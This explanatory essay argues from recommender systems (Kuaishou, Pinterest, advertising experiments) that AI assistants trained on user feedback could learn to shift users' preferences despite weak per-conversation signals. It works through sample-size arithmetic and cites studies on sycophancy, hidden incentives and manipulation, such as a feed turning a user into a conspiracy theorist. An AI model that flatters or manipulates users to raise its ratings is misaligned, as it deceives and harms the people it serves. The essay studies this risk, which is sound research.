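# Recommender systems as evidence that AI assistants could learn to influence users from weak signals

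## The argument from recommender systems

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders the items a user sees, such as the posts in a Facebook feed, the next video on YouTube, or the products on an Amazon page. Amazon launched the first widely known large-scale recommender system in the late 1990s, and social media companies followed in the 2010s. These systems learn by showing people something, recording how they react, and adjusting what they show next.

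Developers of AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Meta AI have also begun to train on their users' reactions, such as a thumbs up or a heart on a reply. An assistant trained this way could learn to change what its users want or believe, because some of those changes lead users to give better ratings. A common objection is that one conversation carries almost no information about whether the assistant changed the user. The usual counterargument is that recommender systems have learned to shift what people want, even though each recommendation has almost no effect on a person.

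### How a recommender works

The big platforms' recommenders share a common core, which the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan describes in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute). The platform logs each user's clicks, likes, shares and seconds watched for each item. By Narayanan's estimate, someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves records on more than half a million videos.

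A model trained on the log then predicts how a user will respond to an item, roughly by looking at how similar users responded to similar items. Scoring every item would take too long, so a cruder step first cuts the candidates to a few hundred. The system ranks those by predicted engagement (recorded use of the service, such as clicks and watch time), with some adjustment for variety. X, formerly Twitter, still works this way. It released its ranking code in January 2026 (PPC Land, *X's algorithm source code drops*). According to the documentation in xAI's *X algorithm*, a neural network predicts the probability of each kind of engagement with a post, and the post's score is a weighted combination of those probabilities.

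The system logs the user's response, and engineers retrain the model on the longer log. The model then learns partly from behaviour that its own earlier recommendations helped to produce.

Platforms rank by engagement because they can measure it immediately and for every item. A company may care more about advertising revenue or whether users return, but Narayanan sees no good way to connect a single ranking decision to those outcomes. The predictions are poor for any single person. On most platforms, users engage with fewer than 1% of recommended posts, and on TikTok with a little over 5%. Recommenders are accurate in the aggregate, and the argument about tiny effects depends on that aggregate accuracy.

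### How an assistant learns from ratings

An assistant starts as a language model that has learned to predict text. Developers train it on examples of good replies and then apply reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this works for ChatGPT. The model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely. For years the scores came mostly from paid annotators. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) explains that users' own feedback appeals to companies because it costs nothing to collect, there is potentially far more of it, and it leads directly to satisfaction, engagement and profit.

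Users can't rate every draft a model writes during training, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict users' feedback and use its predictions instead. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes in unusual detail how Meta did this. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can leave a heart on a reply, and they do so for about 0.1% of replies. The team assembled a million replies, each labelled as having a heart or not, and included enough replies with hearts to make up 10% of the set. They used this set to train the reward model, a classifier that estimates the probability of a heart from the reply and up to ten previous turns of the conversation. The assistant then wrote four candidate replies to a prompt, and training moved it towards the one that the reward model scored highest. For other prompts, the team used two other reward models,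 trained on annotators' judgements of helpfulness and safety, in the same way.

The heart model's training examples end with the reply and the reaction to it. They don't include what the user did the next day or came to believe a month later. This kind of training is myopic, meaning that it rewards only the immediate response to each action.

### Russell's claim and the objection to it

The best-known statement that recommenders change people comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, in the book *Human Compatible* (2019). Russell writes that companies typically design content-selection algorithms to maximise click-through, the probability that a user clicks on an item. Russell argues that the solution is to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than to show people what they already like. The system can keep supplying predictable users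 with items they will probably click, which earns the company more. Russell adds that people with extreme political views tend to click more predictably. In Russell's account, the algorithm therefore learns to modify the user's mind to raise its own reward, and the consequences include the resurgence of fascism.

YouTube switched from click-through to watch time in 2012, and Facebook ranks by a weighted mix of likes, reactions, reshares and comments, but the argument works about as well with any of these measures. Predictability is also not quite the right target, since a user who never clicks on anything is perfectly predictable but provides no engagement. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022), a later paper that Russell co-wrote, gives a better formulation, in which the incentive is to shift users' preferences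 so that they are easier to satisfy. It represents a user's preferences as a list of numbers *u* and an item as a list *x*, and takes the user's engagement with the item to be the product *u* · *x*.

Suppose a user likes politics and cooking equally, so that *u* = (0.5, 0.5). An article purely about politics, *x* = (1, 0), scores 0.5. If months of political articles move the user to (0.9, 0.1), the same article scores 0.9. The engagement score has risen, but it doesn't show that the user's tastes have changed. Some tastes produce more engagement than others, either because more content matches them or because they are stronger.

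In *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, the economist Zach Freitas-Groff (2021) accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would do what Russell describes, but found it surprising to claim that this is already happening. Freitas-Groff reasoned that making people more predictable is hard, so any gain an algorithm of the time could get from it would be much smaller than the noise, and much smaller than the gain from showing people content that suits their existing preferences.

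These are two objections, and more data helps with only one of them. Random variation averages out over many users while a real effect stays the same size, so a large enough platform can in principle overcome noise. The competition from ordinary good recommendations doesn't average out. Suppose 6% of viewers click on item A, which has no lasting effect on them, and 5% click on item B, which raises the chance of a click on every later recommendation by a hundredth of a percentage point. Showing B lowers the chance of a click now by one percentage point, and it takes a hundred further recommendations to make up the loss. A system that counts only the next click will therefore choose A however many users it has, while one that counts clicks over the next thousand recommendations will choose B by a wide margin.

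In an awkward third case, the item that gets the most clicks today is also the one that changes users most. The system would then show it for the clicks alone, and the change in users would be a side effect that training had not selected for.

Freitas-Groff asked for evidence, "especially empirical evidence". A year later Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, including Russell, wrote that the degree of undesirable and manipulative influence in practice "has yet to be measured", which is a considerably weaker claim than the one in Russell's book.

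### What counts as a preference shift

A click rate can rise for several reasons. The simplest is better matching. If a user has always loved 1970s musicals, the system can infer this from their viewing history and move musicals up the page without changing the user's tastes. Another reason is new information. In Freitas-Groff's example, a user discovers an unfamiliar YouTube channel through a recommendation and goes on to watch the follow-up videos. This gives an algorithm an incentive to introduce channels of that kind, but the user may have wanted such videos all along.

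A preference shift is a change in what a person wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who at first never wants to see conspiracy theories. If a recommender shows them to him anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and always wants to see them.

*Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) points out that when a system repeatedly retrains on its users' behaviour, it becomes difficult to tell from usage records whether the system has learned about the users, the users have changed by themselves, or the system has led them to behave in ways that raise its score. Researchers also often use "preferences" loosely to include beliefs, which makes it harder to distinguish a change in preferences from a response to new information.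 A change in an outlet's audience can look like a change in individual readers' views. An outlet that publishes inflammatory stories may attract readers with extreme views and drive moderates away, so its average reader becomes more extreme although nobody has changed their mind.

Preference shifts can be welcome. Ashton and Franklin's test is whether the user wants to have the new preference, as someone might be glad to have come to like mushrooms. The argument about weak signals requires only that a system can learn to cause preference shifts, whether or not they are bad.

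### Present, revealed and pursued incentives

Bob's case also shows why the time horizon matters. Carroll, Foote and colleagues give the first conspiracy video a reward of −100, because Bob hates it, and each later one +100, because by then he no longer does. Influencing Bob therefore loses reward over one step, but over any horizon longer than two steps, the policy with the highest total reward is to turn him into a conspiracy theorist and keep him one.

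*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) defines terms for describing a system's incentives. An incentive is *present* to the extent that some behaviour would raise the system's score. It is *revealed* if training would lead the system to that behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and experience, and *hidden* otherwise. It is *pursued* if the system behaves that way.

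Krueger and colleagues give the example of a recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks. Some kinds of user are easier to predict than others, so the recommender has an incentive to drive away the difficult ones. Myopic training can hide this incentive because it ignores which users come back. In simulations, they found that an outer loop, which selects among trained systems or settings by their measured results, can reveal it again. Even then, the system may not pursue the incentive if the behaviour is too hard to learn or if it can improve its score more easily in other ways.

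Russell infers that recommender systems pursue the incentive to influence users from the fact that the incentive exists. Freitas-Groff accepts that it exists but doubts that current systems pursue it. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022) raises a different doubt: slow changes in users would not be discernible over short periods, so in theory a system could not learn to cause them. This doubt is about whether the training data reveal the incentive. More data alone does little to resolve it, because a training process that looks only as far as the next click will ordinarily miss an effect that appears a month later. But platforms do more than train on the next click. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) raises the possibility that when a company repeatedly retrains and tunes its systems and keeps whatever earns most, this creates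 pressure towards long-term influence, even if each system optimises only short-term metrics.

### The argument in steps

With these terms in place, the argument from recommenders to assistants runs as follows.

1. The per-interaction effect is tiny: one recommendation or one reply changes the average user's later behaviour or views by far less than they vary anyway.
2. Recommender systems nevertheless learn to shift what their users want.
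3. They can do this because they have a great many interactions to learn from, feedback on nearly all of them, and metrics that reach weeks or months ahead.
4. AI assistants have these features too, or will have them.
5. So the weakness of the signal in any one conversation is no safeguard against an assistant's learning to influence its users.

The argument removes only one reason to think AI assistants won't learn to influence users, which is that the signals they learn from are weak. It leaves open whether any particular assistant influences users, or whether something else, such as a competing reward for honesty, prevents it.

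Both sides can accept the first premise. The argument depends most on the second, which is the one Freitas-Groff disputes. The third could be false even if the second were true in some looser sense. Feeds might change people only because the most clickable items happen to be the ones that change them, in which case recommenders are no evidence that training can pick up a tiny delayed effect.

The fourth premise predates the current assistants. Krueger and colleagues warned in 2020 that the problem can arise wherever developers train on human feedback, since one way to please people is to make them easier to please. The newest comparison of feeds and assistants is *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026). Feeds record clicks and dwell time, while assistants receive requests, corrections and personal disclosures. An assistant can also write a new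 answer to the objection the user has just made, instead of picking from existing posts as a feed does. Li and colleagues offer the comparison as a guide to what researchers should investigate, and say it doesn't prove that the two technologies have the same effects.

A difference in how the two systems are rewarded weakens the analogy. A recommender's reward depends on how users respond at the time, so changing a user's preferences can raise it immediately. An assistant's reward model reflects the preferences of the people whose feedback trained it. While that model stays fixed, training does not reward the assistant for changing anyone's preferences. Carroll, Foote and colleagues argue that a fixed reward model instead risks holding people to their old preferences. Their example is a therapy chatbot that keeps encouraging the unhealthy habits of thought that a user endorsed at the start.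 An assistant can be rewarded for changing users only when developers collect new ratings and retrain it, or when they choose between versions of it by how users behave over time.

Companies have reasons to do both. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* argues that randomised comparisons of product versions could select for assistants that keep people coming back. When OpenAI withdrew an excessively flattering version of ChatGPT in April 2025, it blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. This is a sensible remedy for flattery that pleases users only briefly, but it also lengthens the horizon, and Bob was worth converting because the horizon was longer.

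## How much data a tiny effect requires

A recommender can learn from a tiny effect only if it has enough data to distinguish the effect from chance. The amount is easiest to calculate for an A/B test, in which a company splits its users at random into two groups, shows each group a different version of the product, and compares the groups' average results.

### The sample-size rule

Suppose each group has *n* users, and the outcome has variance σ² across users. Independent variations partly cancel, so the average of one group has variance σ²/*n*. The difference between the two averages has variance 2σ²/*n*, so its standard error, the typical size of its chance variation, is σ√(2/*n*).

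By convention, analysts call a difference significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time, which means it has to exceed 1.96 standard errors. They also usually want an 80% chance of passing that threshold when the effect is real. For that, the true difference δ must lie another 0.84 standard errors above the threshold, or 2.80 in all. Setting δ equal to 2.80 × σ√(2/*n*) and solving for *n* gives

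*n* = 2 × 2.80² × σ²/δ² ≈ 16σ²/δ² users per group.

*All about Sample-Size Calculations for A/B Testing* (Zhou, Lu and Shallah, 2023) calls this a widely adopted rule of thumb in academia and industry.

For a yes-or-no outcome with probability *p*, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*). If half of all users return in a given week, the variance is 0.25, and detecting a change of 0.1 percentage points takes 16 × 0.25/0.001², or 4 million users per group. Detecting a change one-tenth that size, 0.01 points, takes a hundred times as many users, or 400 million per group, because the formula divides by the square of the effect.

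Rare outcomes also require more data. Detecting a 1% relative rise in something half of users do takes 160,000 users per group. Detecting the same relative rise in something that happens 0.1% of the time, such as a heart on a Meta AI reply, takes 160 million replies per group.

A learning system can learn from less data because it doesn't have to be confident about any one effect. It can favour whichever version has the higher average so far. With 500,000 users per group instead of 4 million, the same 0.1-point difference is about one standard error, and a significance test would usually miss it. But the better version will still have the higher average about 84% of the time. With 40,000 users per group, it will do so 61% of the time. A system that makes thousands of such choices will gradually move towards the better options, although many of its choices will be wrong.

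### A retention test at Kuaishou

The Chinese video company Kuaishou has reported an effect of about this size. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a recommender that tries to strengthen the relationship between a user and an author, meaning someone who posts videos or streams live. It estimates the future clicks, longer views, follows and paid gifts between the two, and adjusts the author's ranking accordingly. A user may not see the same author again for a long time, and the company's logs supplied two consecutive interactions for a pair only 47% of the time. The researchers therefore trained another model to predict the state of the pair at its next interaction.

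In a simulator that the team built from Kuaishou data, this system produced more than six times as much watch time per session as an ordinary ranking model. The gains were far smaller on the live short-video feed, where the team gave the system to 20% of users from November to December 2024. Average watch time rose by 0.131%, and weekly retention, the share of users who come back in a week, rose by 0.021%.

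Li, Gao and colleagues describe these gains as statistically significant, but for this test they don't give the number of users, the baseline retention rate or a confidence interval. They also don't specify whether 0.021% is a change in percentage points or a relative change. For a rough check, we can use the group sizes from an earlier test of the same method on the Kwai live-streaming feed, where the treated 20% came to over 20 million people and the other 80% served as the control group. Suppose the groups in the retention test were 20 million and 80 million, and the gain was 0.021 percentage points. The standard error is σ√(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂). With a baseline retention of 50%, this comes to 0.0125 points, so the gain is 1.7 standard errors and falls short of significance. With a baseline of 90%, which seems more likely for an app that many people open daily, the standard error is 0.0075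 points and the gain is 2.8 standard errors. If the 0.021% is relative, the gain at a 90% baseline is 2.5 standard errors. The result is believable if retention was high or the groups were larger than assumed here.

Two techniques could have made the test more sensitive. One is repeated measurement. The test ran for several weeks, so the company could have averaged each user's retention over those weeks. If the weeks were independent, averaging eight of them would improve sensitivity as much as having eight times as many users. But people who return one week tend to return the next, and if the correlation between any two weeks is 0.5, eight weeks provide less information than two independent ones. Zhou and colleagues ran into this problem with repeated sessions. Using the standard formula, they calculated that a test on 10% of traffic would take one week, but the estimate rose to four weeks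 when they allowed for the correlation within each user.

The other technique, variance reduction, subtracts the part of the outcome that each user's earlier behaviour predicts. If earlier behaviour has a correlation of 0.7 with the outcome, this removes about half the variance and therefore about halves the number of users needed. In the Kuaishou example with 50% retention, the gain would rise from 1.7 to 2.4 standard errors.

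Li, Gao and colleagues add that at Kuaishou's scale a 0.02% gain in retention reflects millions of additional active users. This looks wrong, unless the figure counts the same people again every week. A gain of 0.02 percentage points is one user in 5,000, so adding even one million users would require a base of 5 billion.

The test measured the combined effect of several weeks of altered rankings. A user may see thousands of videos in that time, so the average effect of one recommendation on retention must be far smaller than 0.021%. The platform could detect the total only because it applied the same change to every recommendation. The result doesn't show why people came back. They may have found more authors they already liked, which would be better matching rather than a shift in preferences.

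### Effects that arrive later

Retention tests compare whole systems. To learn which recommendations to make, a system also has to identify which earlier action caused a later reward, a problem called credit assignment.

Suppose the system takes an action, records the next *T* rewards, such as clicks, and scores the action by their total. Each reward has independent noise of variance σ². The noise in the total has variance *T*σ², so its standard deviation is σ√*T*.

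If the action raises only one later reward, by ε, the signal-to-noise ratio is ε/(σ√*T*), where *T* is the horizon. A horizon a hundred times as long cuts the ratio to a tenth, so the system needs a hundred times as many users to detect the effect equally well.

By contrast, a lasting change in the user that adds ε to every later reward raises the total by *T*ε, so the ratio of effect to noise becomes *T*ε/(σ√*T*) = ε√*T*/σ. This ratio rises with the horizon, so a lasting preference shift is easier to distinguish from noise when the system adds up rewards over a longer period.

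The calculation has so far treated all users as alike. In practice some people click far more than others whatever a platform shows them. Call the variance of these stable differences τ². A user's personal level contributes to every one of the *T* rewards, so it adds *T*²τ² to the variance of the total. The ratio is then

*T*ε/√(*T*²τ² + *T*σ²) = ε/√(τ² + σ²/*T*).

As *T* grows, σ²/*T* approaches zero and the ratio levels off at ε/τ, so observing the same users for longer adds almost nothing. Subtracting each user's own baseline, such as their click rate before the action, removes τ but adds a little noise from the baseline. With *T* observations before the action and *T* after it, the ratio is ε√*T*/(σ√2), which again rises with *T*.

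The table applies the sample-size rule to the hypothetical item B from the previous section, which raises the chance of a click on every later recommendation by 0.01 percentage points. The baseline click rate is 5%, and in the cases where users differ, their click rates have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points.

| What the system compares | Users needed per group |
|---|---|
| One later recommendation | 76 million |
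| Total clicks on 1,000 later recommendations, only one of them affected | 76 billion |
| Total clicks on 1,000 later recommendations, all affected, users alike | 76,000 |
| The same, but users differ | 715,000 |
| The same, after subtracting each user's click rate on 1,000 earlier recommendations | 150,000 |

With 10,000 recommendations before and after instead of 1,000, the last figure falls to about 15,000, while the figure without a baseline only falls to about 650,000. A large platform could have enough users for any of these figures except the 76 billion. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* raises the concern that slow changes in users are too faint to learn from. That concern is therefore much stronger for a one-off delayed effect than for a lasting shift.

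An experiment at DeepMind shows how noise between an action and its reward disrupts learning. In *Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value*, Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018) placed a simulated agent in a maze where it could look for a coloured square. The agent then spent 30 seconds collecting apples in another room, and finally earned 10 points if it picked the matching colour from four squares. The apples had nothing to do with the square, but their points went into the same total. When the apples were worth nothing, agents that gave enough weight to distant rewards learned to look for the square. When the apples earned a random number of points, the agents learned more slowly, and when the researchers raised the variance of those points without changing the average, performance collapsed.

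Hung and colleagues define the signal-to-noise ratio as a squared quantity, and find that when the variance of the intervening rewards is large, the ratio is inversely proportional to that variance. This agrees with the formula for a single delayed effect, which when squared is ε²/(*T*σ²). Their ratio also grows in direct proportion to the number of independent episodes averaged.

Engineers often reduce the noise by discounting, which gives less weight to later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a reward 100 steps away keeps about 37% of its weight, and one 1,000 steps away keeps less than 0.01%. This makes training more stable, but it also removes most of the benefit of a lasting shift, because the shift would show in later rewards, which carry little weight.

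*Advantage Amplification in Slowly Evolving Latent-State Environments* (Mladenov, Meshi and colleagues, 2019), a Google paper, estimates that recommendations influence a user's satisfaction or interests over periods of up to 10,000 to 100,000 steps. According to the paper, the long-term effect of any single recommendation is often much smaller than differences in immediate reward. In the paper's simulation, a system chooses between "chocolate" items, which get more engagement at once but slowly lower the user's satisfaction, and "kale" items, which do the reverse. Satisfaction affects all later engagement, but the system has only a noisy estimate of it. This noise made the estimated long-term values of chocolate and kale almost impossible to tell apart at most levels of satisfaction, and the system learned very poor policies.

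The proposed remedy was to make the system repeat each choice several times in a row. The long-term difference between five chocolates and five kales is larger than the difference between one of each, so it is easier to learn. At best, this almost doubled the reward the system earned under noise. The drawback is that the system can't change its choices quickly, which matters little if satisfaction changes slowly.

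Language models have the same difficulty over shorter spans. According to *The Optimal Token Baseline* (2026), the noise in a training update grows like a random walk as the model's output gets longer, and a single reward at the end makes this worse because it multiplies every step by the same noisy result. *TRACE* (2026) describes the problem in agents that make tens or hundreds of tool calls before they answer, and gives each call its own reward. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (Zhao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses the user's next message as a noisy judgement of what the agent has just done. Most of the improvement came in telecom tasks. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the improvement disappeared when the researchers randomised which reactions counted as positive or negative, so the model had been learning from the content of the reactions. All three methods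 work within one task or conversation, and none of them would credit a reply for a change in the user that appears a month later.

### Advertisers' experiments

Advertising is an older attempt to change what people want, and advertisers have good reason to measure whether it works. *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2013) analysed 25 online field experiments by large American retailers and financial firms, which had spent $2.8 million on the campaigns. The median campaign reached over a million people.

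In a typical retail campaign, the advertiser spent 14 cents per person. To earn a 25% return on that at a gross margin of 50%, the campaign had to raise sales by 35 cents per person. But sales averaged $7 per person with a standard deviation of $75, since most people bought nothing and a few spent a lot. The sample-size rule gives 16 × (75/0.35)², or about 735,000 people per group, to detect that the campaign had any effect. Lewis and Rao calculate that an experiment with 200,000 people in total would miss this campaign's effect 74% of the time.

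Deciding how much to spend requires far more precision. A 10% return differs from a return of zero by 2.8 cents of sales per person, and detecting that difference takes about 115 million people per group. Only three of the 25 experiments could reliably distinguish a 50% return from zero, and none could do so for a 10% return. In the published version, *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2015), the median confidence interval on the return was over 100 percentage points wide.

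Lewis and Rao argue that when information is this scarce, there is little "selective pressure" on how much firms advertise, and they find that similar firms in the same industry spend vastly different amounts. Companies had strong incentives, large experiments and decades in which to learn, but they still did not converge on how much to spend. An outer loop that selects among versions of an AI system by a noisy measure of profit could fail in the same way.

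Recommenders can measure clicks, which vary much less relative to their average than sales do. The standard deviation of an individual's sales was about ten times the average. In the example behind the table, the standard deviation of a user's click rate over 1,000 recommendations is about 0.4 times the average. Because the rule squares this ratio, detecting the same percentage change takes several hundred times fewer users. The advantage shrinks when a platform measures revenue instead of clicks. In Kuaishou's test on the Kwai live-streaming feed, revenue rose by 38.64%, but even with over 20 million treated users, the 95% confidence interval ran from 13% to 60%.

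### What more data does not fix

Averaging removes random noise but leaves systematic error in place, so a larger data set can give a more precise wrong answer.

Confounding is the most familiar example. Lewis and Rao imagine an advertisement that costs half a cent to show and earns $30 from each extra buyer, so it breaks even by persuading one viewer in 6,000. If the advertiser aims it at people who were already ten percentage points more likely to buy, the difference in purchases between viewers and non-viewers will be about 600 times the true effect. Recommenders target their audiences even more closely. A platform shows conspiracy videos mostly to people predicted to watch them, so its logs will show a strong link between seeing such videos and watching more of them later, even if the videos changed no one.

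Random choices break this link. An A/B test assigns users at random, and a system can also vary some of its own recommendations at random and learn from the results, as Kuaishou's did. Learning small causal effects depends on the amount of data that contains this random variation, which may be a small part of the log.

Drift is harder to avoid over long periods. A user's tastes change with age, the season and the news, so a baseline from last month goes out of date, and eventually a longer measurement period adds more noise than signal. The group of users changes as well. Dmitriev, Frasca and colleagues (2016), in *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments*, warn that unstable cookies, survivorship bias and selection bias can produce apparent long-term effects. With survivorship bias, the average changes because some users have left, as when an inflammatory outlet loses its moderate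 readers. Adding users doesn't help, because the same thing happens among them.

A platform may also train on a surrogate reward, an early signal chosen because it predicts a later outcome. If longer sessions predict retention only because loyal users have longer sessions, training on session length will lengthen sessions but may not improve retention, however many sessions the platform records.

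Finally, the system may lack the information it needs. Mladenov and colleagues separate errors caused by too little data from those caused by a poor summary of the user's history, and call the second kind "irresolvable". A recommender that keeps only a user's last hundred clicks can't distinguish a bored user from a contented one if those clicks look the same for both.

### Measuring one change and searching for it

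The sample-size rule gives how much data is needed to compare two versions that someone has already built, but a system that learns to influence users first has to find the influential behaviour among a vast number that have no effect.

Suppose a company tests a million candidate behaviours, none of which works. At the usual 5% threshold, about 50,000 of them will appear to work. The company can guard against this by demanding stronger evidence. A threshold strict enough for a million tests raises the 16 in the rule to about 80, so each test needs only about five times as many users. The bigger difficulty is that each behaviour needs its own users. At 4 million users per group, even a thousand separate tests would take billions of users, although companies can reduce that number somewhat by running several tests on the same people.

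*Power Analysis is Essential* (Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues, 2026) notes that large companies run tens of thousands of A/B tests a year, which is far fewer than the roughly 10²⁰ possible sequences in a feed that fills ten places in a row from a hundred videos. Tests that are too small also give misleading results. Kohavi and colleagues followed up an earlier study of whether rounded shapes on a web page attract more clicks, and their much larger tests suggested little or no effect. When a test has little chance of detecting a real effect, statistically significant results tend to exaggerate it, so a company that keeps the changes that appear to work will keep many that do nothing.

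Training doesn't have to test every behaviour separately, because a neural network uses the same parameters for many users and items. If angry political videos make people click more for weeks afterwards, data from millions of different videos and viewers will affect how the network treats anger. With that many examples, even a very small effect may be enough for the network to learn from. But if a particular sequence of forty videos would convert one person, the system may never try it twice, so it has little data from which to learn that the sequence works. Training is therefore more likely to produce crude and general forms of influence. For an assistant, flattery is possible in almost every conversation, so it would be far easier to learn than a plan to change one user's politics over several months.

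## How recommenders turn delayed outcomes into frequent signals

Platforms want users to stay for months or years, but they can't wait that long to evaluate each change to a feed. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and 4 universities. The experts agreed that companies care most about results over a quarter or a year, and that ordinary experiments are too short to measure those results. Engineers therefore train recommenders on surrogate rewards, which arrive sooner and more often.

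### Why retention is hard to train on

Feeds collect enormous amounts of implicit feedback, which is behaviour recorded without asking the user. In the most common layout of Kuaishou's app, videos play automatically, so there is no click to log. *KuaiRand* (2022), a dataset from the app, explains that viewing time becomes an important signal instead. *SWIM* (2026), which describes one of Kuaishou's ranking systems, reports that over 400 million people use the app each day, for more than two hours each on average. If they watched each video for 30 seconds, Kuaishou would log almost 100 billion viewing times a day. Retention provides far less data, because the company learns only once per user each day whether that person came back.

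The outcome also comes late. Cai, Zuo and colleagues (2023) explain in *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* that Kuaishou's users return hours or days after a session. By then a user may have watched hundreds of videos, and the log doesn't show which of them brought the user back. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem in shopping in *DCEO*. If a company labels every item with the user's later spending, all the items that one person saw get the same label, whether or not they contributed to that spending.

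Many return visits have little to do with the recommendations. Cai and colleagues mention the effects of weekends, public events and the habits of heavy users. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (Jiang, Ordorica and colleagues, 2025) also mentions notifications, and points out that a person may come back for something unrelated to their last visit.

### Pinterest's downstream rewards

Pinterest has published one of the most detailed accounts of how a company works around these problems. Its users browse images called Pins, tap one to enlarge it, and can save it to a collection. The app shows related Pins under the enlarged one, and some users go from Pin to Pin for a long time. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company trains its ranking models to favour Pins that lead to more activity later.

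The team first looked for behaviour on a single day that predicts a lasting increase in use. Among people who had been active on at most one day in each of the two weeks before that day, they identified the roughly 4% who were active on at least three days in each of the two weeks after it. The team took 174 measures of what people did on the day itself from the logs, such as saves, searches and the variety of Pins they looked at, and combined these into about 1,000 candidate signals.

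All of these counts rise when someone sees more Pins. To correct for this, the team divided each count by the number of Pins shown, then subtracted the same user's median rate over the previous two weeks. A person who normally saves 2 of every 100 Pins shown, but today saves 5 of every 100, gets a score of +0.03.

They then trained a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, to predict who would become a regular user. It scored a person who became one above a person who didn't 65% to 70% of the time. Guessing would achieve 50%, so a day's behaviour predicts the change only modestly.

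Correcting for exposure reversed some of the results. People who clicked on more Pins or glanced at more topics seemed more likely to become regular users before the correction, but less likely after it. Saving Pins, moving from Pin to Pin, and engaging deeply with several topics predicted regular use with or without the correction.

Two further analyses linked these actions to return visits. After enlarging and saving a Pin on the home feed, users averaged a further 7.8 feed views before leaving, compared with 4.45 from the home feed alone. After sessions longer than five minutes, the median user came back about 2.2 hours sooner than after shorter ones. Wang and colleagues infer that deeper actions lead to longer sessions, faster return and better retention, but acknowledge that the evidence is observational. Someone planning a wedding, for example, would save a lot of Pins, stay a long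 time and come back soon whatever Pinterest recommended.

From this analysis the team built three kinds of surrogate reward:

- **Deeper sessions.** A Pin earns credit for the saves, downloads and screenshots that follow it in the same session, and later actions count for less. If the discount is 0.9 per event and the user saves a Pin at the second and fifth events afterwards, the credit is 0.9 + 0.9⁴, or about 1.56 saves.
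- **Very short views.** A Pin loses credit if the user enlarges it, leaves almost at once and does nothing of value afterwards. Such views are about as common as saves, so they provide plenty of data.
- **Adoption of new interests.** Pinterest groups a user's past activity into clusters of similar Pins and measures how similar a new Pin is to each cluster, on a scale where 1 is the maximum. If the user engages with a Pin that scores below 0.6 against every cluster, the example counts double in training. The company calls this "use case adoption".

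The ranking model already predicted immediate actions such as clicks and saves. For the first two rewards, the team added more predictions to the same model. A Pin's final score is a weighted sum of all the predictions. Suppose Pin A has an immediate prediction of 0.30 and a downstream prediction of 0.2, while Pin B has 0.28 and 0.5. With weights of 1 for the immediate prediction and 0.1 for the downstream one, A scores 0.32 and B scores 0.33. The app shows B first, although the user is slightly less likely to respond to it immediately.

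Engineers tune the weights separately with a search program called HyperOpt, looking for settings that improve metrics related to retention and leave immediate engagement unchanged. The system labels each recommended Pin with what the user did later that day, anywhere in the app, so the labels don't measure retention. Outcomes over several weeks enter only when engineers choose which rewards and weights to keep, which makes this an outer loop around a model that learns from same-day outcomes. A new data system has cut the time from an idea for a reward to an experiment from about three weeks to two days, so engineers can try more ideas.

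### What the rewards achieved

Pinterest tested the rewards on the home feed with 1.5% of its traffic, for three to four weeks at a time. A "successful session" in these results has at least one meaningful action, which can be as little as searching or enlarging a Pin.

| Reward | Successful sessions | Total time in the app | Another result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deeper sessions (downloads and screenshots) | +0.36% | +0.10% | Weekly active users +0.1% |
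| Penalty for very short views, second launch | +0.16% | +0.35% | Unsuccessful sessions −0.40% |
| Adoption of new interests | +0.10% | +0.15% | Weekly users with two or more kinds of interest +0.18% |

When Pinterest added rewards for deeper sessions to the model that ranks notifications, weekly active users rose by a further 0.11%. These effects are small, but a test of this size can detect them. If 1.5% of traffic means about 7.5 million of Pinterest's 500 million users, and about 70% of users are active in a given week, the test is just large enough to detect a 0.1% rise under the sample-size rule.

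The first version of the penalty for short views, which set the limit at one second for everyone, failed. The overall figures for the home feed improved, but as the team kept measuring, retention and engagement among less active users began to fall. The new ranking also sent people from the home feed into chains of related Pins at the expense of other parts of the app.

For regular users, the chance of a useful action rises sharply once a view lasts about a second, but for less active users it rises at about half a second. The one-second limit had therefore penalised Pins that less active users might well have acted on. The team lowered the limit to half a second for this group and tuned the weights again. In the month-long test that followed, the trends in daily and weekly users were positive for both groups.

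In this case, a longer measurement showed that the surrogate was wrong for some users. The ranking model couldn't have detected the error alone, because it was already predicting and avoiding short views, as it was trained to do.

### New interests as discovery or influence

The system receives the reward for new interests when it draws people into subjects outside their history. Wang and colleagues intend this because they believe that retention depends on helping users find new uses for Pinterest as well as on serving their existing tastes.

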